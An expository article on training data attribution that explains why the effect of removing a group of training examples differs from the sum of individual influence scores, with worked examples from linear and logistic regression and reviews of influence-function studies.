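# Non-additive effects of removing groups of training examples

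## What it means for training examples to interact

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from a training set, a collection of examples such as labelled photographs or passages of text, to which an algorithm fits the model's parameters. Research on training data attribution tries to trace a given behaviour back to the examples responsible for it. The basic experiment is to remove one example, retrain the model from scratch, and measure the change in some quantity, such as the error on a test photograph. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, most attribution methods estimate this change instead and give each example a single score.

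Practical questions usually concern many examples at once. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) mentions the data from one experimental batch, one demographic group, or one paid crowdworker. The easy way to estimate a group's effect is to add up its members' scores. That sum can be too high or too low because each example's contribution depends on which others are present.

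### Outcomes, removals and the second difference

D is the full training set and S is any subset of it. The outcome function v maps each S to a measured behaviour of a model trained on S, such as its test loss, accuracy, or margin (the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one). The units included or left out can be larger than single data points. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) defines the same function over whole datasets.

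The group removal effect of a group G is the outcome after retraining without G, minus the outcome with all the data:

v(D without G) − v(D)

When G has only one member, this is that example's leave-one-out effect.

Now take two examples, a and b, and hold the rest of the data fixed. Four outcomes matter: v(both), v(a only), v(b only) and v(neither). Removing the pair changes the outcome by v(neither) − v(both). Removing a alone changes it by v(b only) − v(both), and removing b alone by v(a only) − v(both). The interaction of a and b is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate ones, which comes to

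v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

This is a second difference, the discrete analogue of a mixed second derivative. It can be regrouped as [v(both) − v(b only)] − [v(a only) − v(neither)], which is what a adds when b is present minus what a adds when b is absent. The interaction is therefore zero exactly when a adds the same amount with or without b.

The second difference also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose v is 1 with neither example, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both. The second difference is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the second difference is 0 and there is no interaction. Whether two examples interact therefore depends on the data, the learning algorithm and the chosen measurement.

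### Either one will do, or both are needed

Let the outcome be 1 if the model gets a test question right and 0 otherwise. In one toy case, either of two training examples is enough to teach the model the answer, and in the other, the model needs both.

| | v(both) | v(one only) | v(neither) | Each separate removal | Sum | Joint removal | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
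| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Removing the examples together does the same damage in both rows, but the damage from removing them separately adds up to zero in the upper row and twice the joint damage in the lower one. Examples are redundant if they can stand in for one another, as in the upper row, and complementary if they are useful only together, as in the lower row. A positive interaction means the examples are complementary only when a higher v is better. If v were a loss, every sign in the table would flip.

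Training examples can be exactly redundant. A k-nearest-neighbour model classifies a new input by a vote among the k closest training points, and *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) shows that deleting l of k + l identical points leaves its predictions unchanged. Most learners change at least slightly when one copy is removed, so in practice redundancy is a matter of degree. *Simfluence* (2023) describes redundancy more loosely, as two examples carrying less information together than the sum of what each carries alone.

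Complementary examples occur when a task requires chaining several facts. Heidari and colleagues built an artificial task in which a model must apply a sequence of additions, such as 2 to 6 to 13 to 16, and each kind of addition has its own training groups. Groups that teach the same step are redundant, and groups that teach different steps are complementary, so the training set contains both toy cases.

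### Interactions among more than two examples

Pairs do not exhaust the matter. Let z₁, z₂ and so on equal 1 for examples in S and 0 for the others. Every outcome function then has exactly one expansion of the form

v(S) = c₀ + Σ cᵢzᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

with terms for single examples, pairs, triples, and onward up to the whole training set. The constant c₀ is the outcome with no examples, which in practice may mean a model trained only on background data that every subset shares. The coefficient of any set A comes from the outcomes of its subsets: add v(B) over all B inside A, with a plus sign when A has an even number of members more than B, and a minus sign otherwise. For a pair, that recipe gives back the second difference, with no other examples around.

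In the toy cases, "both needed" expands to z₁z₂, and "either suffices" expands to z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. The interaction degree is the largest number of units that appear together in a term with a nonzero coefficient, so it is 2 in both cases. An outcome is additive if its degree is 1 or less, and summing separate effects is guaranteed to work only for additive outcomes.

With d examples there are 2ᵈ coefficients, and the high ones can matter. Take three copies of the same useful example, any one of which suffices:

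v = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃

Removing any one or two of the three copies from the full set changes nothing, but removing all three lowers the output from 1 to 0. With the third copy present, the second difference of every pair is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so testing every single copy and every pair would show no effect and no interaction. The pair coefficients in the expansion are −1, but the triple coefficient of +1 cancels them as long as the third copy remains.

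Whether two examples interact at all can also depend on which other examples are present. Suppose a question needs one example from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}. Then v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄), which expands to a nine-term polynomial of degree 4. If 2 and 4 are absent, 1 and 3 are perfectly complementary. If 2 is present, example 1 adds nothing whether or not 3 is present, so its interaction with 3 is zero.

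### Adding data reverses the error

The interaction can also be computed by starting from neither example and adding them instead of removing them. Adding a alone changes the outcome by v(a only) − v(neither), adding b alone changes it by v(b only) − v(neither), and adding both changes it by v(both) − v(neither). Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect gives v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither), the same expression as before, even though the single effects have changed sign.

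So the same interaction causes opposite errors for addition and removal. With two redundant examples, adding either one alone has an effect of +1, and adding both also has an effect of +1. The sum of the individual effects, 2, is too large, whereas for removal the sum, 0, was too small. With complementary examples, adding either one alone has an effect of 0, so the sum is too small.

This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, removing a coherent group (one whose members share a source, feature, class or gradient direction) often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, observe that additive scores overestimate the effect of adding a set of near-duplicates to the training set. Koh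 and colleagues explicitly connect the two cases, noting that where influence estimates understate the effect of removals, they tend to overstate the effect of additions. These patterns don't hold for all groups, since complementary groups show the reverse.

The reversal matters in data selection. Scoring candidates one at a time and taking the top few counts near-duplicates repeatedly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) traces this fault to the interactions that pointwise scores leave out. The sign convention can also differ between fields. Koh and colleagues note that statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to a point, which is the negative of the removal effect.

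### Three meanings of "individual influence"

"Interaction" between training examples can refer to at least three quantities, which differ even for a model as simple as an average. For example, suppose the model is the mean of ten numbers that sum to 0, two of which equal 9, and the outcome is the value of that mean, which is 0.

Removing both 9s leaves eight numbers that sum to −18, so the mean falls from 0 to −18/8 = −2.25, which is the true group removal effect.

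The exact leave-one-out effect of a 9 is the change in the mean when only that 9 is deleted. The remaining nine numbers sum to −9, so the mean falls from 0 to −1. Each 9 therefore has a leave-one-out effect of −1, and the two effects add up to −2.0.

The first-order influence is a derivative. If each 9 has weight 1 − t, raising t from 0 to 1 removes the 9s gradually, and the weighted mean is −18t/(10 − 2t). The slope at t = 0 is −1.8, so a linear extrapolation to t = 1 predicts a change of −1.8, or −0.9 for each 9. The actual change is −2.25, because the curve bends downward as the total weight shrinks.

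The average effect over random subsets measures how much deleting a 9 changes the mean in a typical smaller training set. If five of the ten numbers are drawn at random, given that a particular 9 is among them, their expected mean is (9 − 4)/5 = 1, because the other nine numbers have mean −1. Deleting the 9 lowers the expected mean to −1. The average effect is therefore −2, twice the leave-one-out effect, because each number has more weight in a smaller set.

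| Meaning | Effect of one 9 | Summed over both |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative (first-order influence) | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Exact leave-one-out | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average over random sets of five | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| True joint removal from all ten | | −2.25 |

The first-order sum is off by 0.45, and only 0.25 of that comes from interaction. The other 0.20 arises because the derivative inaccurately estimates the effect of removing even a single 9. Experiments that compare summed influences with retraining measure the two errors together, so a paper may be wrong to attribute the whole discrepancy to interactions.

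Heidari and colleagues put the leave-one-out effect and the averages on one curve, g(t), which is the average amount a given example adds when every other example is included independently with probability t. At t = 1 all the others are present, so g(1) is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. The Banzhaf value is g(½), and the Shapley value is the average of g(t) over all t from 0 to 1. Both values come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide credit among players. A linear datamodel, which is a linear regression that predicts the outcome based on which examples were included, also gives averaged scores.

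The curve g(t) is 1 − t for the redundant pair and t for the complementary pair. Both curves equal ½ at t = ½ and average ½, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values give each example half the credit in both cases. These scores sum to the correct total, but they don't show whether the examples replace each other or depend on each other. The slope of the curve shows this, and for a single pair it equals the interaction. With more examples, a flat curve is weaker evidence of no interaction, since interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

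### The first-order formula and why it adds up

Let the model have parameters θ, and let the trained values θ̂ minimise the average loss over N examples. The target function f is whatever one reads off the parameters, such as the loss on a held-out example. To estimate the effect of removing G, give each of its losses an extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ_D ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε Σ_G ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

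θ(0) is the trained model. At ε = −1/N, the extra terms cancel the losses of the examples in G, so retraining without G means moving from ε = 0 to ε = −1/N along the path θ(ε).

The gradient of the objective is zero at every point on that path, because every point is a minimum. Differentiate this condition with respect to ε at ε = 0. If gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the result is

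H · dθ/dε + Σ_G gᵢ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ

A step of −1/N moves the parameters by roughly (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ. Replacing f by its tangent at θ̂ then gives the first-order influence of the group:

(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_G gᵢ

The group G enters the approximation only through a sum of gradients. H⁻¹ and ∇f(θ̂) do not depend on G, so the influence of a group is always the sum of its members' influences. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity is a property of the approximation, and that the true effect of removing the group need not be additive.

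The derivation makes two linear approximations, one of how the parameters change as examples are removed and one of how the target function depends on the parameters. Either can miss an interaction. In the ten-number example, the target is the parameter itself, so the second approximation is exact. All of the error comes from the first, because the formula divides by ten although only eight numbers remain. Second-order estimates restore some of the curvature that one approximation or the other leaves out.

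The formula needs a smooth loss and an invertible H, but H is often not invertible for neural networks. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and replaces H with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H with a small multiple of the identity added to make it invertible. The estimate remains additive because the same matrix still acts on every gradient. It is not additive if the target changes with the group. Koh and colleagues give the example of self-loss, the loss on the removed points themselves, which needs a separate calculation for each group.

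Choi and colleagues also warn that a sum near zero doesn't mean the members hardly matter. If one of the other eight numbers in the example were −9, it and a 9 would have influences of +0.9 and −0.9. Removing both would leave the mean at exactly 0, because the two have sizeable effects in opposite directions and don't interact.

A predictor that adds up a fixed list of scores is additive however the scores are computed. Heidari and colleagues prove that any such predictor has interaction degree at most one, and they apply this result to influence functions, TracIn (which uses gradients recorded during training) and TRAK (which uses gradients from trained models). Recomputing the scores for each new training subset would avoid this limit, but it would also lose much of the computation saved by using a fixed list.

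### Training noise and measures of accuracy

Two training runs of a neural network on the same subset usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the outcome of training on a subset as a random variable and study the distribution of models that an algorithm produces. From here on, v(S) means the average outcome over training runs. Fixing the random seed gives exact answers for that seed only. Heidari and colleagues, who retrained on all 256 subsets of eight groups, note that this does not give the average over training randomness.

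Noise makes interactions harder to estimate than removal effects. If outcomes vary with standard deviation σ from run to run, and each subset gets r independent runs, the standard error of a removal effect is about 1.4σ/√r. A pair interaction combines four averages instead of two, so its standard error is 2σ/√r. Detecting an interaction of σ/10 at two standard errors takes 1,600 runs for each of the four subsets, or 6,400 trained models for one pair of examples. Measuring every pair in a large dataset this way is impractical.

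Researchers who test an estimate against retraining mostly use one of two measures. Spearman rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the predicted effects and the ranks of the true effects, and it equals 1 when the two orders are the same. Explained variance, or R², is 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true effects from their mean. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and is negative when the predictions are less accurate than guessing the mean every time.

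The choice between rank correlation and R² matters because summed influences often rank groups correctly but misestimate the size of their effects. Suppose three groups have true effects of 1, 2 and 3, and the estimates are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The rank correlation is 1, but R² is −0.75, because the squared errors add up to 3.5 and the squared deviations of the true effects from their mean add up to 2. Koh and colleagues and Heo and colleagues report rank correlations, while Choi and colleagues report R², so their figures are not directly comparable.

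## Why removals compound in linear regression

In least-squares linear regression, the effect of deleting any group of examples has an exact formula, so one can work out on paper why joint and separate removals differ. Each of the N training examples has a vector xᵢ of p features and a numerical target yᵢ. The algorithm picks the coefficients β̂ that minimise the sum of squared residuals, where the residual eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂ is the target minus the fitted value. If X is the table of features, with one example per row, the fitted values are

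ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ. (The Hessian in the first-order formula is also written H, but it is a different matrix, which for squared error is XᵀX up to a constant.) The entry hᵢⱼ is how much the fitted value of example i rises when the target of example j rises by one. An example's leverage is its diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, and the off-diagonal entry hᵢⱼ is the cross-leverage of examples i and j. Leverages lie between 0 and 1. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, they add up to p, so the average leverage is p/N.

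### The formula for deleting k examples

Let G be a group of k training examples. The held-out residual rᵢ of an example i in G is its target minus the prediction of a model trained without G. A substitution gives the vector r of these residuals without retraining.

If we replace the target of each example in G with the prediction of the model trained without G, then fitting all N examples gives that same model, because it already has the smallest possible error on the other examples and fits the new targets in G perfectly.

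The original fit and this new one both use all N examples. Their targets differ only inside G, where each has dropped by rᵢ. By the definition of H, the fitted values inside G drop by H_GG r, where H_GG is the k × k block of leverages and cross-leverages among the deleted examples. The fitted value of member i also went from yᵢ − eᵢ to yᵢ − rᵢ, which is a drop of rᵢ − eᵢ. So r − e = H_GG r, and

r = (I − H_GG)⁻¹ e

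where e holds the ordinary residuals of the members of G. The prediction for a new input x drops for the same reason, so the group removal effect on that prediction is

−Σ_G hₓᵢ rᵢ, with hₓᵢ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

The computation only requires inverting a k × k matrix. The argument also holds for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients, with XᵀX + λI in place of XᵀX.

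When only example i is removed, the formula gives rᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ). For squared error, first-order influence gives −Σ_G hₓᵢ eᵢ. The first-order sum, the sum of leave-one-out effects and the true joint effect have the same form and differ only in the residual for each deleted example. The first-order sum uses eᵢ, the leave-one-out sum uses eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ), and the joint effect uses rᵢ. The exact formula is also the Newton approximation, which has no error when the loss is quadratic but has some for classifiers.

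### Cross-leverage is the only source

Written out for one member, the equation r − e = H_GG r becomes

rᵢ = (eᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ rⱼ) / (1 − hᵢᵢ), summing over the other members j of G

If all the cross-leverages inside G are zero, the sum vanishes and every rᵢ equals its leave-one-out value. The joint effect on any prediction is then exactly the sum of the leave-one-out effects. For a pair a and b, subtracting the two leave-one-out effects from the joint one leaves the interaction:

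−h_ab [hₓₐ r_b/(1 − hₐₐ) + hₓ_b rₐ/(1 − h_bb)]

The whole expression is a multiple of the cross-leverage h_ab, so the two removals don't interact when h_ab is zero, even if high leverage makes the effect of each one much larger than its first-order estimate.

Cross-leverage depends on the rest of the data. Deleting a third example c changes h_ab to h_ab + h_ac h_cb/(1 − h_cc). Two examples with no cross-leverage can therefore interact after c is deleted, if c has cross-leverage with both.

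This result holds for predictions, which are linear in the coefficients. If the target function is a squared test error, its curvature adds another interaction. Suppose the model predicts a test point perfectly, a and b have no cross-leverage, and deleting either one shifts the prediction by 1. Each deletion alone raises the squared error from 0 to 1, while deleting both shifts the prediction by 2 and raises the error to 4. The interaction is therefore 2 in the loss and 0 in the prediction.

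### Two identical points

In a simple example, the model y = βx has one feature, no intercept and ten training points. Eight of the points have x = 0.25 and y = 0. The other two, a and b, are identical, with x = 1 and y = 5. The squared feature values sum to 2.5, so the fitted slope is (5 + 5)/2.5 = 4. Points a and b each have a residual of 5 − 4 = 1 and a leverage of 1/2.5 = 0.4. Because they are identical, their cross-leverage is also 0.4.

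The matrix I − H_GG has 0.6 on the diagonal and −0.4 off it. Its inverse has 3 on the diagonal and 2 off it, so both held-out residuals are 3 + 2 = 5. Each unit of residual in the sum moves the slope by 0.4, which gives the following estimates for deleting both points:

| | Residual per point | Sum | Slope without a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order influence | 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
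| True joint removal | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The last row is easy to check because the eight remaining points all have y = 0. The first-order sum is a fifth of the true effect, and the sum of the leave-one-out effects is a third of it.

The inverse can be expanded as the series I + H_GG + H_GG² + …, which makes the pair's total residual 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … = 10, with each term 0.8 times the one before. First-order influence includes only the first term. Leave-one-out effects also include the feedback from each point to itself, but not the feedback between the points. Deleting a lowers the slope from 4 to 3.33, which increases b's residual and leaves less data to constrain the fit. Deleting b then lowers the slope to 0.

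If the targets of the two points are instead 1 and −1 and everything else stays the same, the fitted slope is 0 and the residuals are 1 and −1. The held-out residuals are 3 − 2 = 1 and 2 − 3 = −1, so deleting both points has no effect on the slope. Deleting either point alone moves the slope by 0.67, in opposite directions. These two effects also add up to 0, so the pair has no interaction despite a cross-leverage of 0.4. An interaction requires nonzero cross-leverage, but whether one appears and how large it is depend on the residuals.

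With more copies, the leave-one-out correction becomes useless. Let m identical points, all with residual 1, together hold 80% of the squared feature values, as a and b do above. Each one's leverage is 0.8/m, and the effect per point is:

| Copies | Leverage of each | First-order | Leave-one-out | True joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1 | 1.09 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 1 | 1.01 | 5 |

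None of the hundred examples looks important individually, and the exact leave-one-out effect of each barely differs from its first-order estimate. Summed over the hundred examples, both underestimate the effect of removing the whole group by a factor of about five.

The ten numbers whose mean fell from 0 to −2.25 follow the same formula, because a mean is a least-squares fit with one constant feature. Every leverage and cross-leverage is 1/10, so the two 9s together have 20% of the total leverage, and dividing the first-order sum of −1.8 by 1 − 0.2 gives −2.25.

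### Masking and swamping

Regression analysts ran into this problem while looking for data points that distort a fit. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed Cook's distance, which measures how far deleting one point moves the whole set of fitted values, scaled by the number of coefficients p and the estimated noise variance s². In the notation above it is hᵢᵢrᵢ²/(ps²), with rᵢ the leave-one-out residual. For a group, the corresponding quantity is rᵀH_GG r/(ps²). DFFITS, associated with Belsley, Kuh and Welsch (1980), measures how much deleting a point changes that point's own fitted value. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) is a book-length treatment of such diagnostics.

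Diagnostics that delete one point at a time take little compute, but they fail in the way the identical points suggest. Roberts, Zheng and Martin warn in *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression* that Cook's distance and DFFITS can both miss influential observations that mask one another, meaning that a point's influence shows up only after one or more others are removed. In the ten-point example, the noise variance is 10/9, and Cook's distance is 1 for both a and b, which is a common rule-of-thumb cut-off. After a is removed, Cook's distance for b is 16. For the pair together, it is 36.

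Removing a raises b's residual from 1 to 1.67, because a was helping to pull the line towards b. It also raises b's leverage from 0.4 to 0.67, because b now holds a larger share of the remaining information about the slope. In general, b's new residual is e_b + h_ab eₐ/(1 − hₐₐ) and its new leverage is h_bb + h_ab²/(1 − hₐₐ). The leverage never falls, whatever the sign of the cross-leverage h_ab, but the residual can move either way. This also limits screening for high leverage, because each of m identical points has leverage at most 1/m. An extreme point that would stand out alone therefore looks ordinary in a cluster of ten.

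Swamping is the opposite error, in which ordinary points look like outliers because unusual ones have pulled the fit away from them. The eight points at x = 0.25 lie exactly on the line y = 0. With a and b in the data, the model predicts 1 for each of them, so each has a residual of −1. The residuals of a and b are the same size, so sorting by absolute residual would not separate them from the eight. Deleting a alone shrinks the eight residuals only to −0.83, and deleting both a and b brings them to 0.

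Lawrance (1995), in *Deletion Influence and Masking in Regression*, separated the joint influence of a pair of cases from the conditional influence of one case after the other is deleted. The second difference, or interaction, is the conditional influence of one case minus its influence when the other is present. Deleting b changes the slope by −0.67 if a is present and by −3.33 if a is absent, so the interaction is −2.67.

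The leave-k-out formula makes it easy to check any one suspected group, but there can be too many groups to check them all. A dataset of 1,000 examples has 499,500 pairs and about 8 × 10¹² groups of five, so finding the most influential group is a search problem with its own algorithms.

### Rescaled influence functions

If most of the first-order error came from each example's own leverage, correcting the individual scores and adding them up would be enough. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) takes this approach. It scores each example i by a Newton step with only that example deleted, and estimates a group's effect by summing its members' scores. For linear regression, the score is the exact leave-one-out effect. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability of a class, it is the first-order influence divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is a generalised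 leverage that includes a factor ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) for the predicted probability ŷᵢ. The method needs one more matrix–vector product per example than ordinary influence.

Rubinstein and Hopkins call the method "additive by definition" and treat this as an advantage, because finding the group of a given size with the largest predicted effect only requires sorting the scores. But the method corrects only the error of each single removal and, like any fixed list of scores, predicts zero interaction for every pair. On the two identical points, it raises the estimate from 2 to 3.33, while the true effect is 10.

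The method is useful because in many datasets with a lot of features, leverage is large and cross-leverage is small. For an unpenalised fit, H² = H, so the squared entries in row i of H add up to hᵢᵢ, and the squares of the N − 1 cross-leverages add up to hᵢᵢ(1 − hᵢᵢ). With 1,600 examples and 512 features, the average leverage is 0.32, so a typical leave-one-out effect is about 1/(1 − 0.32) = 1.47 times its first-order estimate. The typical cross-leverage of an example with average leverage is √(0.32 × 0.68/1,599), or about 0.012, so any one pair interacts very little.

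Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five two-class problems, using logistic regression with a mild penalty. Four use features from a pretrained image or audio network, and the fifth uses word counts from emails. For each dataset and each way of choosing groups, they removed 40 groups, each containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, and refitted the model. Some groups were random, and others consisted of points that were close together, had similar values of one feature, or had high estimated influence. They measured the total predicted probability of a class on some test points, the total loss on those points, and the loss on the full training set, including the removed points.

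In scatter plots of predicted against actual effects, the rescaled estimates mostly fall along the diagonal and agree with the full Newton step, while ordinary influence usually underestimates the effect. On the cat-versus-dog images, ordinary influence does not rank the groups correctly, because groups chosen in different ways follow different curves. The rescaled method also has visible errors, especially on the audio dataset.

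Two further experiments support the explanation by leverage. When Rubinstein and Hopkins shrank a dataset of film reviews with 512 features, ordinary influence was accurate while examples far outnumbered features, but got worse as the number of examples fell. On a set of dog and fish images with more features (2,048) than examples (1,800), ordinary influence became accurate only under a strong penalty, which lowers every leverage. In a third test, they added one mislabelled image to the training data and estimated the effect of removing it. Rescaling greatly improved the estimate, but a single removal involves no interaction, so this test provides no evidence about groups.

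Koh and colleagues had left open why influence estimates for groups are usually too small and yet correlate well with the true effects. Rubinstein and Hopkins answer that the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) always exceeds 1, and that if it is about the same for most examples, the first-order estimates are roughly proportional to the true effects but smaller, which explains why the rank correlation is good and R² is poor. This can't fully explain the underestimates for coherent groups, because in the table of identical points each of the hundred copies has a factor of only 1.01, yet the first-order sum is a fifth of the true effect.

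### How large a group can rescaling handle?

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the difference between their estimate and the full Newton step. For least squares, the Newton step is the true joint effect and the rescaled estimate is the sum of leave-one-out effects, so their theorem bounds the interaction itself. Let c be the largest absolute cross-leverage between two examples, h the largest leverage, R = 1/(1 − h), e_max the largest absolute residual, and hₓ the largest absolute cross-leverage between the test input and a training example. For groups of up to 1/(2cR) examples, their result then implies

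|interaction| ≤ k² · c · e_max · hₓ · (1 + 2R)(1 + R√h)

The bound is proportional to c, as the exact formula requires, and it grows with k² because a group of k examples has about k²/2 pairs. The two identical points have c = 0.4 and R = 1.67, so the theorem covers groups of at most 0.75 examples and doesn't apply to that pair.

For random data with more examples than features, c is about √p/N, up to logarithmic factors. Rubinstein and Hopkins conclude that the rescaled estimate has a small relative error as long as k is well below N/√p. They calculate that an earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions, by Giordano and colleagues (2019), covers only groups of up to about N/p² examples in the same setting. For 9,600 examples and 2,048 features, that is less than one example.

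Ignoring constants and logarithms, the scale N/√p can be set against the largest groups in their experiments:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | N/√p | Largest group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 71 | 80 |
| Cats and dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 212 | 480 |
| Spam emails | 4,137 | 3,294 | 72 | 207 |

The estimates were good in most of the plots even for the largest groups, which are outside the range the theorem covers. The theorem assumes that all the cross-terms add in the same direction. In the example with 1,600 points, each member of a group of 80 has 79 cross-leverages of about 0.012. Their contributions combine to roughly 0.1 of a typical held-out residual if their signs are random, but to 0.9 if they all have the same sign. The larger total far exceeds the correction for the example's own leverage. A group whose feature vectors point the same way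 and whose residuals have the same sign is much closer to the same-sign case.

Random groups have a smaller problem. Removing k of N examples at random takes out about k/N of the data in every direction, which makes the fit slightly easier to move, and leave-one-out scores cannot account for this. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, propose multiplying the rescaled sum by N/(N − k). For logistic regression with Gaussian features, where k and the number of features p are both well below √N, they show that this factor changes the estimate for random groups by about (kp + k^1.5 p^0.5)/N². The corrected estimate is within about kp/N² of the Newton step, which is also the size of the Newton step's own error. The correction therefore matters most when k is larger than p. For the worst possible group of each size, the rescaled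 sum without the correction is about as accurate as the Newton step.

In their simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 features, and also on film reviews, the doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods for large random groups. The second factor depends only on the group's size, so the estimate gives two near-duplicates the same boost as two unrelated examples. Among groups of the same size, the estimate is still a sum of individual scores. Suppose we added 990 points that share no features with the ten in the example above. The effects of removing a and b would not change, but with N = 1,000 and k = 2, the doubly rescaled estimate would be 3.34, against a true 10.

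### Conditions that keep the interaction small

Two or three examples with low leverage can interact only weakly, because the cross-leverage of any two can't exceed √(hᵢᵢhⱼⱼ) in absolute value. If every leverage is below 0.01, so is every cross-leverage. More data or a stronger ridge penalty lowers all the leverages. A large group can still interact strongly, as the hundred copies in the table do even though each has leverage below 0.01.

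Near-orthogonality makes removal effects approximately additive for groups too, since examples with no cross-leverage don't interact, however many there are. Two examples are nearly orthogonal in this sense when xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ is close to zero. The angle between their feature vectors can be misleading. Suppose one example has only the first feature and another has only the second. Their vectors are perpendicular, but if the two features tend to occur together in the rest of the data, the off-diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is nonzero and the examples interact.

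For a larger group, what counts is how much data remains in the directions it occupies. Pick a direction u in feature space and compute the group's share of the data along it:

Σ_G (uᵀxᵢ)² / Σ_D (uᵀxᵢ)²

Let ρ be the largest share over all directions, which is also the largest eigenvalue of H_GG. The group's held-out residuals, measured by the length of the vector r, are at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as large as its ordinary residuals. If a group holds at most 5% of the data in every direction, its held-out residuals are at most 5.3% larger than its ordinary ones. The pair a and b holds 80% of the data in the only direction, so the factor is 5. Without a penalty, if a group contains every example in which some feature is nonzero, then ρ is 1, the matrix I − H_GG has no inverse, and the remaining data do not determine that feature's coefficient.

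## Coherent groups removed from logistic regression models

In logistic regression, an example with features x and predicted probability ŷ adds ŷ(1 − ŷ)xxᵀ to the Hessian of the training loss. Since ŷ depends on the coefficients, removing some examples also changes the curvature that the others contribute, so the leave-k-out formula that is exact for linear regression is only approximate here. Logistic regression is still convenient for experiments because, with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, the training loss has a single minimum. Retraining on the same subset therefore always gives the same model, and there is no training noise to average out.

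In 2019, Koh and colleagues used logistic regression to test how well summed influence predicts the effect of removing large groups. Earlier work on the accuracy of influence estimates had focused on single examples, and they knew of no experiment that removed a constant fraction of the training data.

### Five datasets and 1,700 groups

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
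| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam emails | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish in images | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

For each dataset, Koh and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, built groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model once without each group. They wanted to make the influence estimates as inaccurate as possible, so most of the groups were coherent. They built groups in seven ways:

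- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- examples from one cluster in feature space
- examples from one cluster of loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive influence on the loss of a particular test point
- examples with large negative influence on that loss

The first five methods gave 100 groups each. The last two gave 100 groups each for six test points, three random and three with the highest loss, which brings the total to 1,700. (MNIST had slightly fewer, because no class holds much more than 10% of the data.)

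They then compared summed influence with the true effect on three target functions: the model's linear score for a test point, the loss on that point, and the self-loss. The Spearman correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every plot. The estimates usually had the right sign but were too small, often by a lot. Koh and colleagues were surprised that the ranking stayed accurate for coherent groups.

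The shortfall combines interaction among the removed examples with the error in each example's first-order estimate. On Diabetes, the average leverage is at most about 127/20,000, or 0.6%, so leave-one-out effects are mostly within 1% of their first-order estimates, and nearly all of a large shortfall must come from interaction. Dogfish has more features than examples, so individual leverages can be high, and the experiment can't separate interaction from the individual errors.

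Two features of the design probably raise the rank correlations. Group sizes vary a hundredfold, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects, especially on self-loss. The design also selected 1,200 of the 1,700 groups for extreme predicted influence on some test point, which spreads out the predictions. Koh and colleagues partly addressed the effect of size by drawing the smallest influential groups from a wider pool of high-influence examples, so that some small groups had only moderate average influence. The correlation among groups of one size and type could still be lower than the pooled correlation.

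### Ranking groups and predicting the size of their effects

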